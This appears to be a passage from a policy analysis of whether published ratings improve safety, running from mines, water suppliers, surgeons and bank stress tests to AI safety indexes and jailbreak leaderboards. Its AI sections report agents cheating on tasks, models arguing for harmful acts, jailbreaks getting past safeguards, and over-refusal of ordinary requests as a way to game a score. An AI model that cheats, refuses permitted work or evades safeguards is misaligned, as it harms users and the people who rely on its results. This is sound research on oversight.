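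Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary by Chicago Booth, where three of them worked, reports about 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries at the SEC-reporting companies' mines. Woody writes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the researchers counted citations per hour of inspection, so a mine could not look safer just because inspectors spent less time there.

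The information was already on the regulator's website, but more investors probably saw it once companies also reported it to the SEC. When a company told the SEC about an imminent-danger order, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. The median share-price reaction to a safety citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse when the company reported it to the SEC.

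Productivity fell by 0.9% relative to the other mines, which suggests that companies made changes that slowed the work and did not merely keep their records differently. The study's main weakness is that the two groups of owners might have diverged even without the law. Congress passed the law a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine in West Virginia, and the disaster alone could have made other listed companies more careful.

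Water customers have much less power than investors because nearly every supplier is a local monopoly. But a 1996 law required suppliers to report each year on the quality of their water, including any violations of federal standards. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only had to provide the report on request, while those with more had to publish it, for example in a newspaper. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it, and those with at least 100,000 also had to put it online.

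*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 Massachusetts water suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules, says severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%. It also notes that a 2011 report by Congress's auditors was less optimistic, and that the suppliers' reports had improved little over the years.

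*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) supports the result nationally but gives a different explanation. The study used records on 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001 and matched larger suppliers with similar smaller ones that faced weaker publication rules. Disclosure reduced health violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted at least four years. The reduction came from having to publish the report, and mailing it or putting it online had no reliable extra effect.

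Customers probably did not cause the improvement by buying less water. Baker and colleagues estimate that people drink only about 3% of the water a household uses, so a family that switched to bottled water would hardly affect the supplier's income. Political pressure is also an unlikely cause, because the effect did not vary with customers' income, education or voting. The researchers think managers most likely paid more attention and improved how they ran the system, but they had no data on what managers did.

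Suppliers might also have changed how they tested. They sample their own water, and earlier research found that some timed or chose samples to avoid finding a violation. The researchers did not check for this nationally, which would have required paper records from more than 46,000 suppliers. Suppliers could also have added extra disinfectant to kill more microbes, the contaminants customers worry about most, but this leaves by-products that may cause cancer. The researchers tested for this and found that violations involving by-products did not rise as those involving microbes fell.

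Ohio required factories and other sites to post a visible sign at every pipe that discharged pollution into a river. Violations then fell by about a third, but total discharges fell by only about 8%, according to *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?* This suggests that violations can fall faster than harm. One possible reason is that polluters made most of their cuts where a small reduction would bring them back under the legal limit.

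### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals would not look worse for taking difficult cases. Fewer bypass patients died in New York after publication, and early researchers credited the report cards with a dramatic improvement in care.

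*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked at the patients those studies had left out. Surgeons usually plan a bypass in advance and can decline to operate, but they can't choose who has a heart attack. It therefore followed about 1.8 million elderly heart-attack patients across the country from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery, and compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends elsewhere.

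Bypasses in those two states went to healthier patients than before, judging by how much hospital care the patients had needed in the previous year. That amount fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states, with no similar fall among heart-attack patients as a whole. More heart-attack patients received a bypass, but all the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital the year before.

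The sicker patients did worse. Their chance of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 9.4%. They also had more repeat heart attacks, and their treatment cost more. It is less clear whether more of them died, because that result depends on whether one assumes New York's report cards took effect in 1991 or 1993.

A hospital's death rate can improve while more people die. Suppose a hospital operates on 100 fairly healthy patients, of whom 2 die, and 100 very sick ones, of whom 10 die. Its death rate is 6%. If it turns away half the very sick patients, 7 of its remaining 150 patients die, and the rate falls to 4.7%. But if 8 of the 50 patients it turned away die without surgery, instead of the 5 who would have died with it, total deaths rise from 12 to 15.

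Dranove and colleagues repeated their analysis on bypass patients alone and found that the death rate had fallen by about one percentage point, similar to what the earlier studies had found. They attribute the fall to the choice of patients rather than to better surgery.

The states' adjustments could not prevent this, because doctors know things about their patients that the records don't show. Two people may both be recorded as diabetic when one is far sicker. Each surgeon also operates on so few people that a few unlucky deaths can ruin a ranking, which gives surgeons a reason to avoid risky patients even if the adjustment is right on average. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Dranove and Jin also cite a finding that bypass surgery in New York became less common among minority patients, relative to white patients,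 after the report cards appeared.

The report cards did some good too. Very sick patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found in *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* that Pennsylvania surgeons with poor ratings or no rating lost patients, while highly rated surgeons and hospitals saw no change. So patients, or the doctors who referred them, used the ratings.

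Dranove and colleagues studied only two states and the first few years, and they warn that hospitals might have improved their care later. They also suggest publishing results for everybody with an illness instead of everybody who has an operation, so that a hospital could no longer improve its score by refusing to operate. Dranove and Jin add that rating whole hospitals may work better than rating surgeons, because a hospital can give its hardest cases to its best surgeons, who might refuse those cases if they were rated individually.

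### Firms that supply their own numbers

The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars, based on inspections, staffing figures from payroll records, and measures of care that come largely from the homes themselves. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites two national studies that found substantial underreporting on at least some of those measures. A home can therefore gain stars by leaving out bad events, and may look better than a neighbour that reports honestly.

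Inspectors return to nursing homes every 9 to 15 months. Critics quoted in *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* complain that homes can predict the visits and fix problems just beforehand, a weakness also found in New York's restaurant inspections.

Publishing accurate figures can still lead managers to neglect whatever isn't published. Before the star system existed, the government collected many measures of nursing-home care but published only some of them. In a study reviewed by Dranove and Jin, Lu examined both sets and found that after publication began, the published measures did not improve significantly and the unpublished ones got worse. Lu found no sign that homes had spent more on care, so they had probably moved effort from one kind of care to another. Another study in the same review found that low-quality homes improved relative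 to high-quality ones, especially where homes had to compete. Publication may therefore have helped some of the worst homes without improving care overall.

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, lets neighbours and investors see which chemicals American factories release. Reported releases fell sharply in the following years, and advocates of disclosure often cite the inventory as a success. But factories estimate many of the figures themselves, and they report a chemical only if they handle more than a set amount of it in a year.

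Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 1,000. If it cuts both by 10%, it drops below the threshold and no longer has to report, so its reported releases fall from 1,000 pounds to zero although it still releases 900. Some of the national decline in reported releases was surely real, but the published totals alone can't show how much.

### When disclosure works, and whether AI tests qualify

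Half a dozen schemes are too few to prove a general rule, and they differ in many ways at once. The table compares them on the features that seem to matter most.

| Scheme | Main source of the data | Ways to look better without improving | Who could put pressure on the firm | Penalty behind the publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace press releases | Government inspectors | Few | Workers, where unions are strong | Fines |
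| Mine-safety records | Inspectors and mine owners | Leave injuries out of the records | Investors | Fines and safety orders |
| Water reports | Suppliers' own tests | Choose favourable samples | Customers, but only weakly | Enforcement of legal limits |
| Heart-surgery report cards | Hospital records, adjusted by the state | Refuse very sick patients | Patients and referring doctors | None automatic |
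| Nursing-home ratings | Inspectors, payrolls and the homes | Omit bad events, neglect unpublished care | Families | Penalties for faults found by inspectors |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Factories' own estimates | Drop below the reporting threshold | Neighbours and investors | None for legal releases |

An improvement is easier to believe when someone independent measures it. The workplace study is convincing partly because OSHA's inspectors decided what counted as a violation. Water suppliers may have improved just as much, but they collected their own samples, so some doubt remains. Outside testers are not always independent. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that garages that test car exhausts may pass cars to win future business, and that corporate bond ratings became more generous and less informative as a third agency gained market share.

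AI safety tests meet this condition when an outsider chooses the prompts and runs them on a publicly available product, as FAR.AI and Gray Swan do. They meet it less well when the evaluator needs a developer's permission to access an unreleased model. California requires summaries of risk assessments, but these may rely heavily on developers' own tests, which makes them more like a nursing home's report on its own care than an OSHA inspection.

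Disclosure also works better when a firm can't easily shift the problem to where the score doesn't count it. An AI developer can't turn away a tester's difficult prompts as a surgeon can turn away a patient, but its chatbot can refuse to talk to difficult users. A chatbot that ended the conversation whenever a teenager mentioned self-harm would do better on a rating that counted only harmful answers, but it would leave some of its most troubled users without help. The Youth AI Safety Institute avoids this problem by also counting missed crisis referrals, much as Dranove and colleagues followed heart-attack patients who never had surgery.

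It is harder to stop a developer from neglecting risks that nobody tests, as nursing homes neglected the aspects of care that had no published scores. A tester can test for more hazards or vary them without notice, but no rating covers every harm an AI model could do. Attackers may also switch to another company's less secure model.

Ratings also help only if people can act on them. Dranove and Jin describe a study of people drawing US government pensions, who could choose among health plans with published ratings. The ratings led only 0.7% of them to change their choice. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person who switched, but only $1.11 averaged over everyone. Most people kept the plan they had, and parents who already use a chatbot, or whose child's school has chosen one, may well do the same.

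AI developers may have more to fear from their own staff. Leading AI researchers are scarce and can easily find another job, which could give them some of the leverage that unions gave workers in Johnson's study of OSHA press releases. But they may not use it over a bad safety score, because those workers were protecting themselves, while an unsafe model mostly endangers other people. Investors could also apply pressure, and the mining study suggests that they are more likely to notice safety results in a financial report than on a separate website. The effect might be small for Google or Meta, whose share prices depend on much more than one model's safety.

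In the workplace, mining and water studies, the publicity concerned violations of existing law. A regulator had already set the limit, so readers did not have to decide whether a score of 70 was good enough. The regulator could also punish firms that broke the limit, and publicity added to that threat. Evidence from schools suggests that publicity alone may achieve little. Hanushek and Raymond, whose work Dranove and Jin review, studied 42 states from 1993 to 2002 and found that laws holding schools accountable for results raised test scores, but that publishing school report cards had no effect of its own.

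Most AI safety scores are not tied to such a limit. A rating of "unacceptable" for a chatbot does not mean that its developer has broken a law, and the state laws in California and New York require developers to disclose their tests but do not set a minimum score. Legislators could attach penalties to a bad result, but this would give developers more reason to cheat. Chicago made its schools accountable for low test scores in 1996. Jacob and Levitt looked for suspicious patterns in pupils' answers, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and found that cheating became more common after the new rule.

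## How secret tests and secret ratings work in bank supervision

Bank supervisors have tested private companies for decades while keeping part of what they learn secret. American supervisors publish the criteria for their routine ratings but hide each bank's grade. They also run stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. They publish each bank's stress test result but long withheld much of the model behind it. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, voted to make the stress tests much more open.

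### A grade that the bank may not reveal

Examiners grade American banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The system is called CAMELS, after the six things examiners assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can find cash when it needs it) and sensitivity to market risks such as changes in interest rates. Anyone can read the criteria. The overall grade is a judgement, not an average of the six.

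A bank's directors and managers learn its grade, but federal rules forbid them to disclose it. In 2005 regulators reminded banks of this because insurers had been asking for the ratings before selling liability insurance to directors. Each quarter, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation tells the public only how many banks are rated 4 or 5, without naming them.

A bad grade still costs the bank money, because it can mean higher insurance premiums, more frequent examinations and limits on expansion. The reward r for a better grade in the inequality c < rΔ therefore comes from the law, so the bank has a reason to improve even though its customers never see the grade.

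The secrecy also has a limit. If private warnings fail, supervisors can issue a formal order, which the law has generally required them to publish since 1989. Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy found that regulators issued more orders and stepped in sooner after this change. Publicity seems to have put pressure on supervisors as well as banks.

### Why supervisors hide the grades

Supervisors keep bank ratings secret mainly because they fear bank runs. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. Its loans are worth $110 million if it collects them over several years, but only $90 million if it has to sell them this week. The bank can repay everybody as long as most depositors stay. If they all leave at once, the last ones lose their money, so each has a reason to leave first. Publishing a grade of 4 could start a run and destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered.

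Something similar may have happened in 1932. A new federal agency was lending to distressed American banks, and bank failures had slowed for a time. Then Congress released the borrowers' names. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* describes how banks became reluctant to borrow because borrowing made them look weak, and an even bigger wave of runs and failures followed. The Depression was ruining banks for other reasons too, so the disclosure can't explain all of the failures.

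Publication had the opposite effect in 2009, when investors could not tell which banks would survive the financial crisis and assumed the worst. Officials tested 19 large institutions and published a result for each. Ten had to raise a total of $75 billion in capital, and nine raised their share privately within six months, according to Michael Barr's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Barr, who was at the Treasury at the time and is now a Federal Reserve governor, gives much of the credit to the government's promise of support, which made it far less dangerous to name weak banks.

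Partial disclosure can also be better than full disclosure or none. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) shows that revealing what a regulator knows can stop banks from sharing risks, but that banks sometimes can't share risks unless the regulator reveals something. Suppose three banks each need $9 billion to survive and can get it only by selling their assets. The assets are worth $12 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion, but only the regulator knows which bank has which.

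If the regulator stays silent, buyers offer each bank the average, $8 billion, and all three fail. If it reveals everything, only the best bank survives. If it names only the worst bank, buyers offer the other two $10 billion each, and both survive.

Supervisors also argue that secrecy keeps conversations frank. Examiners can demand documents, but they learn more if managers mention a problem before it appears in them. This resembles the argument for letting AI evaluators work confidentially, but the argument is weaker for banks because they have no right to refuse an examination.

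### Whether examiners know more than investors

Keeping the ratings secret matters only if they contain something investors don't already know. The economists Allen Berger and Sally Davies found in 1998 that downgrades contained bad news that reached share prices only later. Upgrades contained little new information for investors, perhaps because banks had already announced their good news.

The advantage fades quickly. In 2000, Berger, Davies and Mark Flannery reported that supervisors were generally worse than the share and bond markets at predicting a bank's performance, unless they had inspected it recently. Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther found that a statistical model based on banks' regular financial reports usually predicted failure better than a grade from an examination more than six months old.

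This research is more than 25 years old, and supervisors now watch the largest banks continuously. But it suggests a published grade would be most informative just after an examiner found a serious problem, which is also when it would be most likely to cause a run on the bank.

### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

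Late in 2021 the Federal Reserve's examiners issued six findings about how the bank managed its liquidity, and in May 2022 they criticised its board, risk management and internal audit. That summer they lowered its management grade to 3, and in November they issued a finding on its handling of interest-rate risk. By the time the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings, about three times as many as similar banks, and its depositors knew nothing about them.

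On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

Publishing the warnings might not have saved the bank, because the most important fact was already public. The bank's accounts showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds that it planned to keep, nearly as much as its equity, but few depositors had acted on that. Its supervisory ratings had also been satisfactory for most of the period of rapid growth, so publishing them in 2021 would have reassured people while the danger was increasing.

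Publishing the 2022 downgrade might have forced the managers to raise capital while they still could. But about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so publishing it might just as easily have started the run six months earlier.

Secrecy did more obvious harm by protecting the supervisors from criticism. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Barr, found that they had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. Outsiders could not complain about 31 unresolved warnings until the Federal Reserve released the records after the bank failed.

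### Stress tests with public results and hidden models

Silicon Valley Bank had not yet taken the Federal Reserve's stress test and was not due to until 2024. The test projects each large bank's income and losses over nine quarters of an imaginary recession in which unemployment reaches at least 10%. The Federal Reserve publishes each bank's results every June. Bank share prices tend to move in response, so investors evidently learn something from the results.

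Since 2020 the result has also helped to set how much capital a bank must have. Capital here means mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets after weighting them by risk. As the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) explains, the test sets an extra requirement called the stress capital buffer:

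buffer = max(D + V, 2.5%),

where D is the largest projected fall in the capital ratio and V is a year of planned dividends. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9.2% in the test and its dividends come to 0.5%, its buffer is 3.3%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is $33 billion. A trick that reduced the projected fall by 0.3 percentage points would free $3 billion for lending or for shareholders.

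Banks learned the recession scenario by mid-February each year, but not exactly how the Federal Reserve would use it to estimate their losses. Until 2018 the Fed gave only a broad description of its models. From 2019 it revealed more about some equations and key variables, and showed how the models worked on hypothetical loans, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). Banks were in a similar position to AI developers who know a test's questions but not exactly how the answers will be scored.

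Some banks gamed the test even without seeing the full models. Barr describes how, in the late 2010s, they bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive just when the banks needed them. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

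Secrecy also made it hard to judge how good the models were. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec objects that outsiders can't verify a confidential model, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that an inaccurate model could make banks waste resources.

### When a secret model makes banks too cautious

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) examine a different cost of secrecy. Banks that don't know the regulator's model may avoid lending that would benefit society because they fear failing the test. But if the regulator reveals the model, banks can game it by choosing risks that it underestimates.

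An example much simpler than their model shows when each problem is worse. Suppose a bank earns 10 on a useful loan and 30 on a dangerous one. The regulator's model wrongly rejects 5% of useful loans and catches only 50% of dangerous ones. If the model rejects a loan, the bank loses the profit and pays a penalty.

If the model is public, the bank makes every loan that will pass. If the model is secret, the bank makes a loan only when

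(1 − p)b > pk,

where p is the chance of rejection, b is the profit and k is the penalty. The bank therefore makes useful loans if k is below 190 and dangerous ones if k is below 30.

| Penalty | Loans made under a secret model | Loans made under a public model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | All useful, all dangerous | 95% of useful, 50% of dangerous |
| 100 | All useful, no dangerous | 95% of useful, 50% of dangerous |
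| 300 | None | 95% of useful, 50% of dangerous |

Secrecy gives the best result when the penalty is moderate. With secrecy, a small penalty doesn't deter dangerous lending, and a very large one deters useful lending too. A 2017 draft by Leitner and Williams similarly finds that when failing a bank is costly for society, secrecy can be the wrong policy, under some conditions, if the bank's own cost of failing is either high enough or low enough. Lazear's argument that high stakes favour a secret test therefore needs qualifying, because very high stakes can stop people from doing useful things that the test might punish by mistake.

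The regulator could keep the model secret and make the test easier. Suppose the easier test rejects only 1% of useful loans and 20% of dangerous ones. A bank facing a penalty of 300 would make all the useful loans and avoid the dangerous ones, but a bank facing a penalty of only 50 would make both kinds. If the regulator doesn't know which sort of bank it is dealing with, no single secret test in this example suits both. The 2017 draft likewise finds that secrecy is not the best policy when the regulator is uncertain enough about the banks.

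In the published paper, some disclosure may be best even when the regulator can make the test easier, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital does little damage. The second condition makes sense because gaming matters less when its consequences are mild. Under some conditions, the best policy is to disclose only on one side of a cutoff.

This evidence doesn't settle how open the real stress test should be, because nobody has measured the two effects well enough to compare them. The macro hedges are good evidence of gaming, but banks complained that an unpredictable test made them hold more capital than they needed. Barr sees some of that extra capital as useful protection and expects banks to reduce it once they can predict their results.

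### What the Federal Reserve has changed since 2025

Banking associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024. They complained that its opaque stress-test models produced volatile results (Hintze, 2026). The Federal Reserve had just announced that it would make the test more transparent. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, was disappointed that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

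In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models, along with their limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It also proposed to invite comments on the scenarios every year and on any important change to a model before using it.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account. On 30 September it approved the reforms by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules largely follow the proposals. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital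 requirements without much effect on their overall level, according to a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

The Federal Reserve argues that openness will make the test fairer and attract corrections from academics and analysts. It also expects banks to plan better and investors to judge risks more accurately. But it acknowledges several drawbacks. The models may become outdated because changing them will take longer. Banks may move into activities whose risks the models underestimate, and may neglect their own risk models. If all the banks rely on the same official model, they may all make the same mistake.

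The reforms include some protection against gaming. The test will use each bank's loans and investments from 30 September instead of 31 December, so a bank can't rearrange them after the scenarios come out. For banks with large trading businesses, the Federal Reserve may pick any date from a whole year instead of a five-month window, which makes it harder for them to look safe just for the test. These banks will also face two sets of market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

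These measures are better at preventing banks from exploiting a new scenario than a published model. A bank can't change last September's loans, but if it knows that the model underestimates the risk of a certain kind of loan, it can make more of those loans before next September. The Federal Reserve could correct the model, but it now has to ask for comments first.

Barr cast the only dissenting vote. He had already compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". He expects banks to object only when a model is too harsh, so each round of comments would weaken the test a little more. His *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) argued that the test was already stagnating because the Federal Reserve had frozen the buffers at outdated levels.

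Barr's historical example is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the American mortgage companies that the government rescued in 2008. Their regulator had put its test into detailed public rules. Scott Frame and colleagues, whom the Federal Reserve cites in its proposal, found that the regulator never updated the model while the rules were in force, and so badly underestimated mortgage losses. The regulator could have published the model and updated it anyway, so the case counts more against slow procedures than against openness.

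The Levy Economics Institute thinks the argument about openness misses a bigger fault in the test, which counts the extra income banks earn from high interest rates but only part of the losses on their bonds. Much the same kind of loss ruined Silicon Valley Bank. The projected fall in capital shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, mainly because projected revenue rose. Publishing the models at least lets critics make this kind of objection in detail, and the Federal Reserve has to answer substantive comments on any important change.

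Barr would prefer to stop using the stress test to set capital requirements and replace the buffer with fixed rules. The Federal Reserve could then keep its models private, run several unexpected scenarios and still publish each bank's results. Banks would have less reason to game a test that no longer decided how much they could pay their shareholders. He admits that fixed rules would fit each bank's particular risks less closely.

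### What AI testers can and cannot borrow

The fear of runs is the best reason for keeping bank grades secret, and it hardly applies to AI. When depositors flee a weak bank, they make it weaker, and the run can bring down healthy banks too. An unsafe chatbot does not become more dangerous when customers leave. A bad rating could drive away a developer's investors, but it would be unlikely to bring down healthy competitors. AI companies that want confidential results need other reasons, such as keeping useful details from attackers.

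Leitner and Williams' worry about excessive caution applies much more directly. If a developer faces a heavy penalty for each harmful answer and doesn't know how the tester will mark borderline ones, it may make its chatbot refuse ordinary questions about medicines or computer security, just as a bank afraid of failing its test refuses useful loans. Publishing the marking rules would reduce that caution but would also show the developer which harmful answers aren't penalized. A tester can reduce this trade-off by also counting refusals of harmless requests, as Artificial Analysis does.

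AI testers could copy the practice of fixing the date of the loans before revealing the scenario, since it serves the same purpose as Cruz and Aji's rule that developers commit to one version of a model before they see the tasks. The comment procedure would be harder to copy, because the Federal Reserve took 21 months from announcing its reforms to approving them, and developers can release several generations of AI models in that time.

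The comparison with bank examiners is least convincing when AI companies use it to defend confidential evaluations. Even with their legal powers, examiners did not get Silicon Valley Bank to fix its problems in time. A private evaluator such as METR can't order a developer to do anything. Its main way to put pressure on one is to publish its findings, which it can't do if it agrees to keep them confidential.

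## Whether AI developers and buyers respond to published safety scores

After outsiders published bad safety results for AI models, some developers' models improved and others got worse. None of these before-and-after comparisons separates the effect of publication from the effects of new laws, private warnings or ordinary engineering. Whether buyers have a reason to respond to the results depends largely on who would be harmed if the model failed.

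### Four editions of the same index

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies since 2024, so the low-ranked ones have had time to respond. Seven companies appear in all of the last three editions, starting with July 2025. Their scores are on a scale where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
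| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

The average score rose by 0.24 points and then lost most of that gain. Over the whole year it rose by 0.07 points, less than a quarter of the difference between a C and a C+.

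Meta looks most like a company that responded to its grades. It got an F in the first edition, according to United Nations University, and has done better in each edition since. By 2026 it had a more detailed safety framework and was running more evaluations. But xAI, which started with a D-, has gone down in the last two editions and now has an F, so bad grades are not always enough to make a company improve.

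Some of the movement in scores probably comes from the grading. DeepSeek's score almost tripled in under five months and then fell by more than half. A company's conduct seldom changes that fast. The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit, and for 2026 it added two indicators and a new reviewer. Meta's gain of 0.26 over the year is much smaller than DeepSeek's swings, so it could be partly noise.

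New laws could also explain why Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks. All five did so as American and European deadlines approached, and they might have done the same if nobody had graded them. Z.ai and DeepSeek have still not published a framework, despite poor grades in three editions.

The index may even have rewarded companies for weakening their safety promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as the main news in the index, and one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Anthropic's grade for its framework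 had risen from C+ to B-, and Meta's from D+ to C-. The reviewers presumably thought that other improvements made up for the lost promises. A company that looked only at its grade would have concluded that weakening the promise did it little harm.

The index has changed what companies tell the institute. Five of the eight companies answered its questionnaire in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine did in 2026. xAI had answered before but stopped, so at least one of the five that answered in 2026 was new. The institute publishes the answers in full, and companies would not have written them without the index. However, filling in a questionnaire takes much less work than making a model safer.

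Low-ranked companies have mostly ignored their grades in public. When a reporter asked about the December 2025 edition, xAI sent an apparently automated reply accusing traditional media of lying, and the other seven companies did not immediately respond.

### What retests found after a weakness became public

Testing a developer's newer models after publishing a weakness gives more direct evidence of whether the developer responded than grading its policies does. In August 2025 FAR.AI released a test of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as joining a terrorist group. Many models that refused to help with a crime readily argued for committing it. On clearly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried to persuade people in about a quarter of cases.

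Six months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 now made almost no attempts to persuade on those topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Two of the three developers improved after publication, but their models' rates were already falling. The test's code is also public, so a developer could have trained on it, and the retest used no new topics. Google's results show no clear response. Its rate rose and fell from one Gemini release to the next without any trend, and the rate for Gemini 3 Pro was about 90% when the model reasoned briefly and 25% when it reasoned at length.

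*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of xAI's Grok in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests. An expert attacker found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, such as chemistry and hacking, the newer model had about as many or more. FAR.AI tested both versions before it published anything, so its leaderboard cannot have caused the change. But the comparison shows that a developer can fix one kind of weakness without fixing the others.

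Even if a retest found a later Grok much safer, it would not show that publicity caused the improvement. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication so that they could improve their security, and that private warning might have been enough.

Private warnings have led developers to address weaknesses. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards while testing the model for OpenAI, and that OpenAI addressed the weakness before release. FAR.AI also found serious weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and worked with Anthropic to reduce them. These cases are better evidence that an outside test led to a repair than any of the cases that involved publicity, though they come from the tester's own account.

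Publicity may have prompted xAI to update Grok 4. Mashable reported that the company changed the model to deal with "problematic responses" after an outside tester got it to explain how to make nerve agents. But FAR.AI could still jailbreak Grok 4.5 cheaply in July 2026, so either the update was narrow or it did not last. Landymore's *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* reports that researchers at Ben-Gurion University found simple jailbreaks still worked on leading models months after the jailbreaks were discovered.

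Some safeguards have improved a great deal. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute took ten minutes to break certain models and seven hours to break their successors six months later. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the differences in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributes the improvement to engineering investment. This does not explain why some companies invested, but Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their layered defences about a year before FAR.AI published its first leaderboard.

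Anthropic, which had done well on that leaderboard, attributed its result to sustained investment in safeguards. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, cautioned that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini. OpenAI and xAI did not respond to a reporter's request for comment.

A company that quotes an outside safety score in its system card evidently expects someone to care about it. But if it quotes only flattering scores, readers learn little about its safety. A low-ranked company reporting its bad score and explaining what it had changed would be better evidence that developers respond to the scores.

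### When the buyer bears the harm and when strangers do

Suppose a buyer can choose between two models and thinks only of its own interests. It will pay extra for the safer one if

premium < sH,

where H is the harm that its choice can be expected to prevent and s is the share of that harm that would fall on the buyer.

A company whose AI agent cheats bears most of the harm itself. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. If a company gave an agent 10,000 tasks a month and each case of cheating cost $50 to find and repair, cheating at those rates would cost the company $4,000 a month with Astra, $40,000 with Neon and $93,000 with Hydrogen.

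| Model | Cases of cheating a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80 | $4,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 800 | $40,000 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1,860 | $93,000 |

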